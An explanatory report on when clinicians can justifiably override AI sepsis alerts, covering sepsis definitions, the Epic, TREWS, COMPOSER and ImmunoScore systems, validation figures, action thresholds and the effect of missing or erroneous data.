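# When clinicians may justifiably override an AI sepsis alert

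## What a sepsis alert reports and what overriding it means

A sepsis alert is a message in a hospital's electronic health record warning staff that a patient may have sepsis or may soon develop it. Software produces the message from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline for adults, reports approximately 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Early treatment probably saves lives, so hospitals want the warning. But many alerts concern patients who do not have sepsis, and clinicians regularly decide not to follow an alert.

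A clinician overrides a sepsis alert by declining some or all of the actions it recommends. Dismissing the pop-up is one way to do this. A physician who accepts the alert on screen and orders blood tests but gives no antibiotics has also overridden part of it.

### Sepsis-3 and the older SIRS criteria

The current definition of sepsis comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), in which a task force of 19 specialists revised the older definitions. The paper defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". It measures organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 (normal) to 4. A patient has sepsis if infection has raised the total by at least 2 points. In hospital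 patients with suspected infection, a score of 2 or more was associated with a risk of death of about 10%.

Only a rise in the score counts towards sepsis, which matters for people with chronic disease. A creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, is worth 2 points by itself. Those points count if the patient's kidneys worked normally last week, but not if the creatinine has been at that level for years.

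Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis. Despite adequate fluids, the patient needs drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above, and blood lactate stays over 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

Before 2016 most clinicians used the SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, which date from a 1991 conference. A patient met them with any two of these signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate over 90, a breathing rate over 20 (or a low carbon dioxide level), and an abnormally high or low white cell count (or many immature white cells). Sepsis was defined as an infection plus two of these signs. But a frightened patient with a pulse of 95 and 22 breaths a minute already meets the criteria, and Singer and colleagues objected that many hospital patients meet them without developing an infection. The criteria also missed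 one in eight patients with infection and new organ failure in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units.

SIRS is still used to screen for sepsis. Prescott and colleagues recommend it and several general early-warning scores over qSOFA, a shorter bedside score, because qSOFA misses more cases. SIRS can work as a screen even though it is a poor definition of sepsis, because a screen can tolerate more false alarms. Clinicians should know which criteria trigger an alert, because SIRS criteria are evidence of inflammation or merely stress, which is further from sepsis than the organ dysfunction that other alerts require.

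Prescott and colleagues call sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single biomarker or test should rule in or out. A low SOFA score alone does not justify an override either, since Singer and colleagues warned that a score below 2 should not delay investigation or treatment that the clinician thinks necessary.

### From the record to the message

Alerts from version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals, are based on a risk score from 0 to 100. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 66 features of the patient's record, using a large set of decision trees. A higher score means a higher risk, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that the score is not an absolute probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

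The hospital then sets a threshold, and the alert appears when the score rises above it. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation and left each health system to choose its own threshold after local testing. If a patient scores 22, then 24, then 27, staff get an alert on the third run with a threshold of 25, but no alert with a threshold of 30, even though the patient and the record are the same. In a statement carried by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses.

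Hospitals differ in who receives the alert. Often a nurse sees it first, repeats the vital signs and calls a physician, who examines the patient and decides what to order. Some hospitals send a team instead. Prescott and colleagues suggest such a "code sepsis" protocol, in which staff from several professions come to the bedside together after a positive screen, though they rate the evidence for it as low certainty.

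So an alert means only that, at a given moment, the entries in a patient's record looked enough like those of past patients marked as septic for the score to cross a threshold the hospital set. Anything that nobody measured or recorded had no influence on the score. Some models also use medication and consultation orders, which are not physiological data, so a physician's own suspicion of sepsis can help trigger the alert they receive.

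The model also keeps updating the patient's score as new data arrive. An override therefore applies only to one alert, and a later alert may be based on results that were not available when the clinician overrode the earlier one.

### Four systems

**The Epic Sepsis Model** has two versions that are easy to confuse. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes version 1 as a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple weighted formula. The best-known critique, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), is about version 1. Hundreds of US hospitals have adopted version 2, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that its accuracy varied considerably among four health systems.

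**TREWS**, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, came out of Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital version that alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a requirement that came from clinicians' feedback. Staff entered their evaluation of the patient on the system's own page. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS in April 2026 as the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device; CIDRAP's news brief *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* connects the two names. According to the FDA's clearance document (2026), the device uses 115 inputs and has one output, a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High", for any adult in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

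COMPOSER is a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, which has used it in its emergency departments. When a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, is often listed with sepsis alerts, but it is a test that a clinician orders once for a patient already suspected of having sepsis. The FDA's order (2024) limits it to patients for whom a clinician has also ordered a blood culture. The test uses up to 22 inputs to place the patient in one of four risk categories. A physician who disagrees with the category is therefore weighing a test result rather than overriding an alert.

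### What an alert asks for, and how soon

Most alerts ask for some or all of five things: an examination, a lactate measurement, blood cultures, antibiotics and intravenous fluids.

Lactate is a marker of metabolic stress, and a high level predicts a worse outcome whatever the cause. Blood cultures can identify the organism, and staff should draw them before giving antibiotics if this does not delay treatment. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 325 emergency patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate. Cultures were positive in 31.4% of these patients before antibiotics and in 19.4% at a median of 70 minutes afterwards.

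The guideline panel suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult. It limits this suggestion to patients with septic shock and those in whom sepsis has reduced blood flow to the tissues, as low blood pressure or a raised lactate may indicate. An alert that prompts the full volume for every patient it flags therefore goes beyond the guideline. A clinician who declines to give the fluids to a patient with normal blood pressure and normal lactate overrides the alert without departing from the recommendation.

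The time limits for antibiotics depend on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock, neither of which the alert can determine. Sepsis is "probable" here when it is the most likely diagnosis, and "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely.

| Clinician's judgement | Without shock | With shock |
|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable sepsis | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
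| Possible sepsis | Rapid investigation; antibiotics within 3 hours of first suspicion if concern about infection persists | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| Low likelihood of infection | Defer antibiotics and monitor closely | No separate recommendation |

The panel made the one-hour limits strong recommendations and the other two conditional, but rated the evidence for all of them, most of it observational, as very low in certainty. A review of 42 observational studies with 190,896 patients, to which the panel added two more observational studies and two randomized trials, linked earlier antibiotics to lower mortality, but the margins of error included no effect. The link was strongest and most consistent in septic shock. The two trials found no benefit, although they enrolled mainly patients without shock and the treatment times in their two arms differed by well under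 three hours. The panel weighed the possible benefit of earlier treatment against the harms of needless antibiotics, including resistance and adverse drug effects. In roughly 10 to 30% of patients first treated for sepsis, the final diagnosis is not a bacterial infection. The three-hour allowance is a compromise between these considerations and gives clinicians time to investigate an alert before treating.

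Both clocks start when a clinician recognizes or suspects sepsis, so on a plain reading an unopened alert starts neither. That would be a poor reason to leave an alert unopened. Once a clinician reads an alert and thinks sepsis is possible, the three-hour clock has started.

### Four kinds of override

*Declining any assessment* means that a nurse or physician reads the alert but neither sees the patient nor rechecks the record. It is the hardest override to defend, because an assessment takes only a few minutes and every later judgement depends on it. The plausible exception is when somebody has just assessed the patient, for example when an alert fires on blood results that the physician reviewed at the bedside ten minutes earlier.

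An alert that nobody reads has not been overridden, because no one made a decision about it. Figures on alert response tend not to separate unread alerts from overridden ones. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* relays a report that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians responded to TREWS much more often, entering an evaluation for 89% of its alerts across five hospitals, and for 73% within three hours. But the 27% without an entry at three hours could include alerts that nobody saw, alerts that somebody saw and rejected, and alerts that staff acted on without entering an evaluation.

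In *assessing but withholding treatment*, the clinician has examined the patient and found a better explanation than infection. When infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, the guideline suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient closely. A physician who withholds antibiotics but does not go back to the patient has followed only part of this recommendation.

A clinician may also *accept some treatments and refuse others*. For example, a physician treating a patient with heart failure, probable pneumonia and low blood pressure might give antibiotics at once but less fluid than the alert proposes, for fear that fluid will build up in the lungs. Prescott and colleagues' advice to fit the volume to the patient and reassess often supports this kind of judgement. They also cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not receive 30 mL/kg within three hours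 had higher odds of dying in hospital, and this held for those with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. The analysis cannot show that the shortfall in fluid caused the deaths, but it makes "heart failure, therefore no fluids" a weak reason when the physician has not considered how much the patient could tolerate.

*Deferring with a set re-check* suits possible sepsis without shock. The physician might order a chest X-ray, repeat the lactate in an hour, and decide in advance to give antibiotics if the value has risen. Physicians defer treatment when they do not yet know whether the patient has sepsis, whereas they withhold it when they judge sepsis unlikely. The re-check needs a set time and a named person responsible for it, because otherwise the patient goes untreated without anyone having decided to withhold treatment. Antibiotics can be deferred for at most three hours if concern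 about infection persists. They cannot be deferred if the patient is in shock, even when sepsis is only possible.

The decision to treat can also be reversed. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend that clinicians keep looking for other diagnoses in patients with unconfirmed infection and stop the antibiotics if another cause is demonstrated or strongly suspected. A physician who is unsure can therefore start antibiotics and stop them later, but cannot undo a delay in giving them.

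### Justified, and still wrong

An override can be justified by what the clinician knew at the time even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. Suppose physicians carefully examine 100 patients with alerts, find a convincing alternative diagnosis for each, and judge each to have a 3% chance of sepsis. They withhold antibiotics and arrange monitoring. If their estimates are right, about three of the 100 will have sepsis. Whether 3% is low enough to withhold antibiotics depends on the harms of treating and of waiting. But if withholding was justified for the other 97, it was also justified for these three, because nothing distinguished them at the time.

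A physician who dismisses an alert without looking into it has made a bad decision, even if the patient turns out to have only a viral cold. "What the clinician knew" has to include what a short examination or a glance at the latest results would have revealed, because otherwise physicians could defend an override more easily the less they checked.

Hindsight is less reliable for sepsis than for most of medicine. Singer and colleagues noted that cultures are positive in only 30 to 40% of sepsis cases, so a reviewer often has no definite answer against which to check an overridden alert. If a patient deteriorates, receives antibiotics six hours later and recovers, two experienced physicians reading the chart may still disagree about whether it was sepsis.

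## How much weight one alert deserves

How much weight a clinician should give an alert depends on the probability that a patient with an alert has sepsis. Researchers have measured that probability in several hospitals, and the best-known measurement comes from the University of Michigan. The clinician must then compare it with the probability at which a given test or treatment becomes worthwhile, a threshold that researchers cannot determine by studying the software.

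### The Michigan study

Wong and colleagues tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported in its documentation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

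Alerts appeared in 6,971 hospitalizations (18% of the total), but 1,709 hospitalizations with sepsis had no alert. The remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, 843 had an alert, a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who had no alert, was 83%. Of the 6,971 patients with an alert, 843 had or developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. These percentages match those in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

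At 12%, staff would evaluate about eight patients for each one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 for the same policy, but the counts above give about eight. It also reports that staff would need 109 evaluations per case if they re-evaluated patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

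The study also examined whether the alerts would have given clinicians new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis and an alert, 183 had not received timely antibiotics (before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it). Those 183 are 7% of all patients with sepsis, though some press accounts misread this as 7% of patients treated late. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. In total, clinicians treated roughly 870 patients late, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

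### Epic's reply and the dispute over the label

Epic was replying to this study when it argued for a higher threshold. The company thought a score of 6 was better suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It called the configuration hypothetical, although Fierce Healthcare reports that Michigan Medicine had adopted that threshold and that it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33%, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

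According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic also complained that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies. The calibration complaint is fair, since a locally adjusted model might have done better, but it does not help a clinician whose hospital has not adjusted the model.

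To train or test a model, somebody must first mark past patients as having had sepsis or not, using a rule called the label. Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, argued in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. Such a model can score well against this label without helping anyone, because clinicians also miss cases.

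To label sepsis cases, the Michigan team combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with diagnosis codes. It counted the codes only alongside two SIRS criteria and a sign of organ dysfunction within six hours, and it discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis and that billing codes alone were too imprecise, but he did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

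Other studies suggest that the label accounts for much of the gap. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite an evaluation in which version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.83 against diagnosis codes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external studies of version 1, covering 922,754 patients or encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65, close to Michigan's. The results varied far more between hospitals than chance would explain, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common.

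The Michigan approach seems better for a clinician deciding whether to act, because an alert is most useful before anyone has started treatment. However, it does not use the Sepsis-3 definition, so the 12% only approximates the chance of sepsis as this report defines it.

### From an alert to a probability

A positive predictive value mixes two things, how common sepsis was in the hospital and how much the alert added. The likelihood ratio separates them. It is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease, and for an alert it equals the rate of alerts among patients with sepsis divided by the rate among patients without it:

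likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.33 / 0.17 ≈ 1.9

A prior probability of 7% means 7 patients with sepsis for every 93 without, or odds of 0.075. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.94 gives 0.146, which converts back to a probability of about 13% (0.146 / 1.146). The table gives 12% because the true prior was 6.6%, which the paper rounds to 7%.

So an alert from version 1 at Michigan a little less than doubled the probability of sepsis. The absence of an alert changed the probability even less, from 6.6% to 5.4%, because its likelihood ratio was about 0.8 (0.67 / 0.83). It therefore gave clinicians very little reason to feel reassured.

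The effect of the same ratio depends on how likely the physician thought sepsis was before the alert. An alert that raises a 30% chance to about 45% would raise a 1% chance to only about 2%. This calculation is valid only if the physician's estimate does not already rest on the same fever and pulse that raised the score. Otherwise, the same evidence is counted twice.

### The revised model

Version 2 predicts sepsis better than version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared them on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13 to 26% for version 2 and 7 to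 14% for version 1.

Two other evaluations ran version 2 without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system that had trained the model on its own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covered 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, which used the standard model without local training. The table compares the results with those of the original Michigan study. The likelihood ratios are calculated here from the published sensitivities and specificities.

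| Site and version | Alert threshold | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 6 | 6.6% | 33% | 83% | 1.9 | 12% |
| Michigan, version 2 | 14 | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 3.5 | 13% |
| OHSU, version 2 | 29 | 6.4% | 60% | 88% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory, version 2 | 37 | 3.5% | 60% | 94% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, version 2 | 35 | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 15 | 20% |
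| Tufts, version 2 | 25 | 3.3% | 62% | 88% | 5 | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham, version 2 | 9 | 2.9% | 82% | 81% | 4.3 | 11% |

At Michigan, the alert's likelihood ratio nearly doubled between the two studies. Its positive predictive value hardly changed, because the later study used the Sepsis-3 criteria and found sepsis in a smaller share of patients. A physician there who looked only at the predictive value might conclude that nothing had improved.

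The 60% sensitivity somewhat overstates how often the software alerts before sepsis. During its first hour of monitoring a patient, version 2 gives no dependable score until a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they had been included, alerts there would have preceded sepsis in about 42% of cases.

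An alert's positive predictive value also depends on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues found a higher value at every threshold under Sepsis-3 than under either the CDC's surveillance definition or a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The value never exceeded 50%, so even a very high score did not make sepsis more likely than not.

Clinicians also need to know which version their hospital uses. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were running version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still running version 1.

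Each percentage in the table is the chance that a patient whose score crosses the threshold at any point in a hospital stay has sepsis later in that stay, perhaps days later. A nurse reading an alert needs to know whether the patient is becoming septic now. When the Tufts researchers tested individual predictions against the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the four-system study, 3 to 5% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

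These lower figures somewhat understate the chance of sepsis after a first alert, because a patient whose score stays high all day without sepsis contributes one false alert to an analysis of patients but many to an analysis of predictions. The chance of sepsis in the hours after a first alert probably lies between the two sets of figures. Silencing repeat alerts can worsen performance. When the Tufts team simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

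### When acting does more good than harm

Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability *p*. Acting on the alert brings a benefit *B* if the patient has sepsis and a harm *H* if not. On average, then, acting gains *p* × *B* and costs (1 − *p*) × *H*. The gain exceeds the cost when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of sepsis above which the action does more good than harm. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so nobody has to measure either on an absolute scale. Each action has its own ratio and therefore its own threshold.

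For antibiotics, *H*, the harm of treating a patient without sepsis, includes side effects and a contribution to resistance. If *B*, the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis, is 20 times *H*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. For a brief re-examination, *H* is mostly a few minutes of a nurse's or physician's time. If *B* is 100 times *H*, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Both ratios are illustrative, and no study cited here measured them. With a ratio of 10, the threshold for antibiotics would be 9%, and with a ratio of 50, it would be 2%. The threshold for examining a patient should be well below the threshold for treating one under any reasonable choice of ratios.

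A low positive predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring alerts. At Michigan there were about seven false alerts for every true one. To defend ignoring a first alert on those figures, a physician would have to believe that the burden of seven unnecessary examinations outweighs the benefit of finding one patient with sepsis.

The physician could fairly reply that colleagues had already treated most of those patients in time, so only the other 183 should count toward the alert's yield. That lowers the yield to 183 of the 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert, or 2.6% (about one in 38). The case for the software is then much weaker, but 2.6% is still above 1%. The workload is also tolerable, at about 22 first alerts a day across the whole hospital during the study period.

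A clinician who has just examined the patient can reasonably respond to a repeat alert by checking what has changed in the record. If clinicians evaluated the patient every time version 1's score exceeded 6, they would find one case in 109 evaluations. That is 0.9%, right at the illustrative threshold, so a full re-examination each time would hardly be worth the effort. Version 2 required 24 to 69 alerts per case over the same four hours, or roughly 1.5 to 4%.

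Dutta and colleagues reached a compatible result with decision curve analysis, a method that adds up true and false alerts after weighting them by this same ratio of harm to benefit. They found a net benefit only at low action thresholds, where a false alert does little harm. On that evidence, the score can justify sending someone to the bedside but is a poor basis for starting treatment without an examination.

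The formula gives a meaningless result if the probability and the benefit refer to different things. Michigan patients without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis during their stay, which is above the 5% threshold for antibiotics, yet nobody would give antibiotics to every patient. The threshold applies to untreated sepsis that is present now, while the 5.4% also includes sepsis that would begin later in the stay and sepsis that clinicians were already treating.

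When a physician postpones antibiotics to examine the patient and measure lactate, the patient loses only the benefit that the delay removes. If an hour's delay removes a tenth of *B*, the benefit of treating immediately is 2 times *H* instead of 20, and the threshold for treating before the examination rises to about 33%, assuming that the examination will spare patients without sepsis the antibiotics. An alert that leaves the probability at 12% therefore calls for a prompt examination first. In septic shock, an hour's delay may remove much more of the benefit, and the threshold falls back towards 5%. The treatment guideline likewise allows up to three hours for investigation when sepsis is only possible, but not when the patient is in shock.

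### The standard for a justified override

From here on, this report uses the following standard: **an override is justified when, after reasonable checks, the probability of sepsis lies below the threshold for the action declined.**

In the earlier example, 100 patients each have a 3% chance of sepsis. Under the illustrative ratio for antibiotics, withholding them denies three patients a benefit of 20 *H* each, a loss of 60 *H*, and spares the other 97 a harm of *H* each. The net gain is 37 *H*, so the override is justified. But 3% is three times the threshold for a re-examination, so the same estimate does not justify canceling the monitoring as well.

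The phrase "after reasonable checks" is needed because the probability of sepsis after an alert is seldom low enough on its own to justify an override. Starting from 12%, findings at the bedside and in the record would have to cut the odds of sepsis to roughly a third before withholding antibiotics met the 5% threshold. A physician who has not looked at the patient has no such findings, so skipping the assessment is hard to justify even when the software is usually wrong. Withholding treatment after a careful assessment is often justified. How much checking is reasonable depends on the action, and declining a second lactate measurement needs less support than declining antibiotics.

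Clinicians cannot tell a 4% chance of sepsis from a 6% chance at the bedside, and the standard does not require them to. A clinician who thinks the probability is close to the threshold can wait, gather more information and decide again within the time the guideline allows. The threshold also depends on the patient. A previous severe reaction to the only suitable antibiotic raises *H*, and a weakened immune system may raise *B*, because untreated infection is more dangerous. Physicians may therefore treat one patient with a 4% chance of sepsis and not another with the same chance, and both decisions can meet the standard.

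## Missing, outdated or wrong data behind an alert

A clinician can reasonably start by checking the values behind the alert, which may be incomplete, out of date or wrong. A mistyped blood pressure can trigger an alert, and so can another patient's creatinine result. The clinician should correct any such defect before deciding whether to dismiss the alert, because gaps and errors can hide sepsis as well as imitate it.

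### How each failure moves the score

When nobody has measured a value, the software either gives no score or fills the gap with an estimate (imputation). COMPOSER, the San Diego model, uses the average for any variable that staff have not yet measured (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). This tends to lower the score of a patient whose true value is dangerous, and it can raise the score of a patient who is healthier than average. The paper warns that unusually sparse data may produce a low score in a patient without obvious signs of sepsis and give staff false confidence.

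*An old value carried forward* makes the score lag behind the patient. COMPOSER updates each variable every hour if a new value has arrived, and otherwise keeps the last one. The score is then too low for someone who has deteriorated since the last reading and too high for someone who has recovered, for example because fluids have restored the blood pressure. To limit the problem, COMPOSER multiplies each value by a weight that shrinks with its age:

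weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × hours / 24)))

The model learns α separately for each variable, starting from 1. At that value, a new reading has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day. The model expresses each value as a distance from the average, so a lower weight moves an old reading towards the average, and a fever recorded a day ago counts about half as much as one recorded now. The weighting cannot account for a fever that began an hour ago and that nobody has recorded.

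A mistyped value can move the score either way. Typing a systolic blood pressure of 128 as 82 raises the score, while typing a pulse of 128 as 82 lowers it. Filing an abnormal result under the wrong name raises that patient's score and lowers the score of the patient it belongs to. Whoever discovers the mix-up needs to find the patient whose result was misfiled, who may be the one with sepsis.

A delayed data feed lowers the sepsis score at first and raises it late. Zhang, Yin and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic model for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024). When staff first see an emergency patient, many vital signs and laboratory results do not yet exist or are not in digital form. One emergency physician estimated that relying on the software alone would put staff three to four hours behind. An alert that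 arrives this late may describe the patient as they were before treatment. The study cannot show how common the problem is, because it had only six participants, recruited through personal contacts. Clinicians' own orders, rather than delayed data, may also trigger some late alerts.

A missing test can carry information, because clinicians order more tests for patients who look ill. A model that learns this pattern may give a patient a higher score merely because a clinician ordered a lactate test, or a lower score because no one did. The FDA's decision summary for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics, shows the pattern. Of 1,002 patients, 305 had all 22 of the test's inputs, and 30% of those had sepsis. The share was 24% among the 546 patients missing one or two inputs and 13% among the 151 missing three or more (percentages calculated from the published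 counts).

A missing test result is weak evidence that clinicians thought the patient less ill, unless the laboratory lost the sample or the ward was too busy to take one. Testing habits also differ between hospitals, and a lactate order is little sign of concern where every patient gets one. For this reason, Shashikumar and colleagues built COMPOSER to use the age of a reading but not how often staff took readings.

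### The ImmunoScore's rules for missing values

Public documents describe the ImmunoScore's handling of missing data in unusual detail. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* lists 12 inputs without which the software gives no score:

- systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and blood oxygen saturation
- white cell count, platelet count, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen
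- procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two blood markers of inflammation

The other ten inputs may be missing: age, lymphocyte count, neutrophil count, sodium, potassium, chloride, total carbon dioxide, albumin, bilirubin and lactate. The software estimates each missing value from the available inputs, using decision trees built on the training data.

Lactate is, surprisingly, on the second list. It had only a modest influence on the scores, ranking 16th of the 22 inputs, so using an estimate may make the score only slightly less accurate. The physician still needs the measured value to decide on fluids and to recognize septic shock.

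While the ImmunoScore software waits for data, its screen lists the tests that staff still need to order and those awaiting results. If a required value is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen reads "No Result". That is half an hour longer than the guideline allows for investigating possible sepsis, so a physician who waits for the score could miss the deadline for antibiotics and then receive no score. Unlike a low score, "No Result" provides no evidence about the patient either way.

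Once there is a score, the screen shows when staff collected each value and which values were unavailable. A sample screen in the decision summary lists a breathing rate of 63 a minute first among the values that raised the risk, but staff collected it more than four hours before the order. The platelet count is 11 hours old, and albumin is unavailable. Anyone who saw this screen on a ward should count the patient's breaths again before doing much else, because breathing rate had the second-largest influence on the ImmunoScore overall and staff usually count it by hand.

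The manufacturer tested whether clinicians could find this information. All 30 participants, half of them nurses, scored above the 90% pass mark on tasks that included finding the collection times and deciding what to do without a result. They answered directed questions about an image on a video call, after training and with the manual available. The test shows that clinicians can find the times when asked, but not whether a busy nurse would look for them unprompted.

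The manufacturer also tested how imputation affects the result. It removed all ten optional values from the data of the 305 patients with complete data and had the software estimate them. The table shows how many patients in each risk category had sepsis, first using the complete data and then using the estimated values.

| Risk category | With sepsis, complete data | With sepsis, ten values imputed |
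|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 78 (2.6%) | 8 of 111 (7.2%) |
| Medium | 12 of 73 (16%) | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| High | 66 of 137 (48%) | 50 of 109 (46%) |
| Very high | 10 of 17 (59%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

With imputed data instead of complete data, most patients (222) stayed in the same category, but 76 dropped to a lower one and 7 rose. Of the 90 patients with sepsis, 14 were in the two lower categories when the data were complete, compared with 34 when data were imputed. Scores probably fell because extreme values raise the score, and an estimate drawn from similar patients is less extreme than the true value.

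The decision summary concludes that the software still met its acceptance criteria. One criterion was that the margins of error for the medium and very high categories should not overlap. In the published figures they do (24 to 47% and 26 to 88%), partly because only ten patients remained in the very high category.

The experiment was deliberately extreme, since most patients in practice lacked one to five values and none lacked more than seven. With five values imputed, 4 of the 95 patients in the low category had sepsis (4.2%). Because the manufacturer deleted the values artificially, the experiment also omits any information carried by a clinician's decision not to order a test. It does show that, for this one product, imputation lowered far more results than it raised.

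### Small errors and gross errors

The manufacturer also simulated measurement error. It altered the inputs for each patient in the validation cohort 1,000 times, by amounts typical of such error, and recalculated the score. The AUROC stayed at 0.81. In the list that Innolitics reproduces, the error is 15.6 mm Hg for systolic pressure, 4 breaths a minute for breathing rate, 1°C for temperature and 15% for lactate.

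Individual scores were less stable than that figure suggests. They varied little near the ends of the scale, but in the middle their standard deviation reached about 7 points out of 100. The boundary between medium and high risk is 30.6, so a patient who scores 28 could have been classed as high risk with an equally valid set of measurements. A physician should treat scores just above and just below a boundary as nearly the same result.

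The simulation did not include gross errors, so none of this applies to them. Recording 82 in place of 128 is an error of 46 mm Hg, almost three times the allowance for systolic pressure. The ImmunoScore consists of decision trees that divide patients at cut-off values. A shift of a few mm Hg crosses few of these cut-offs, but a drop of 46 can place a patient in branches that otherwise contain patients in shock. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because 82 falls within the simulation's acceptable range for systolic pressure, which runs from 0 to 250. The AUROC would not reveal it either, because it summarizes the ranking of hundreds of patients and hardly changes with one badly wrong entry, even if that entry determines how staff treat the patient.

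The FDA requires manufacturers of sepsis software to test the effect of altered and missing inputs, but its order does not specify how large the alterations must be. The requirement also covers TREWS, which the FDA cleared under the same regulation. A claim that such a product is robust to input error is therefore incomplete without the size of the errors its manufacturer simulated.

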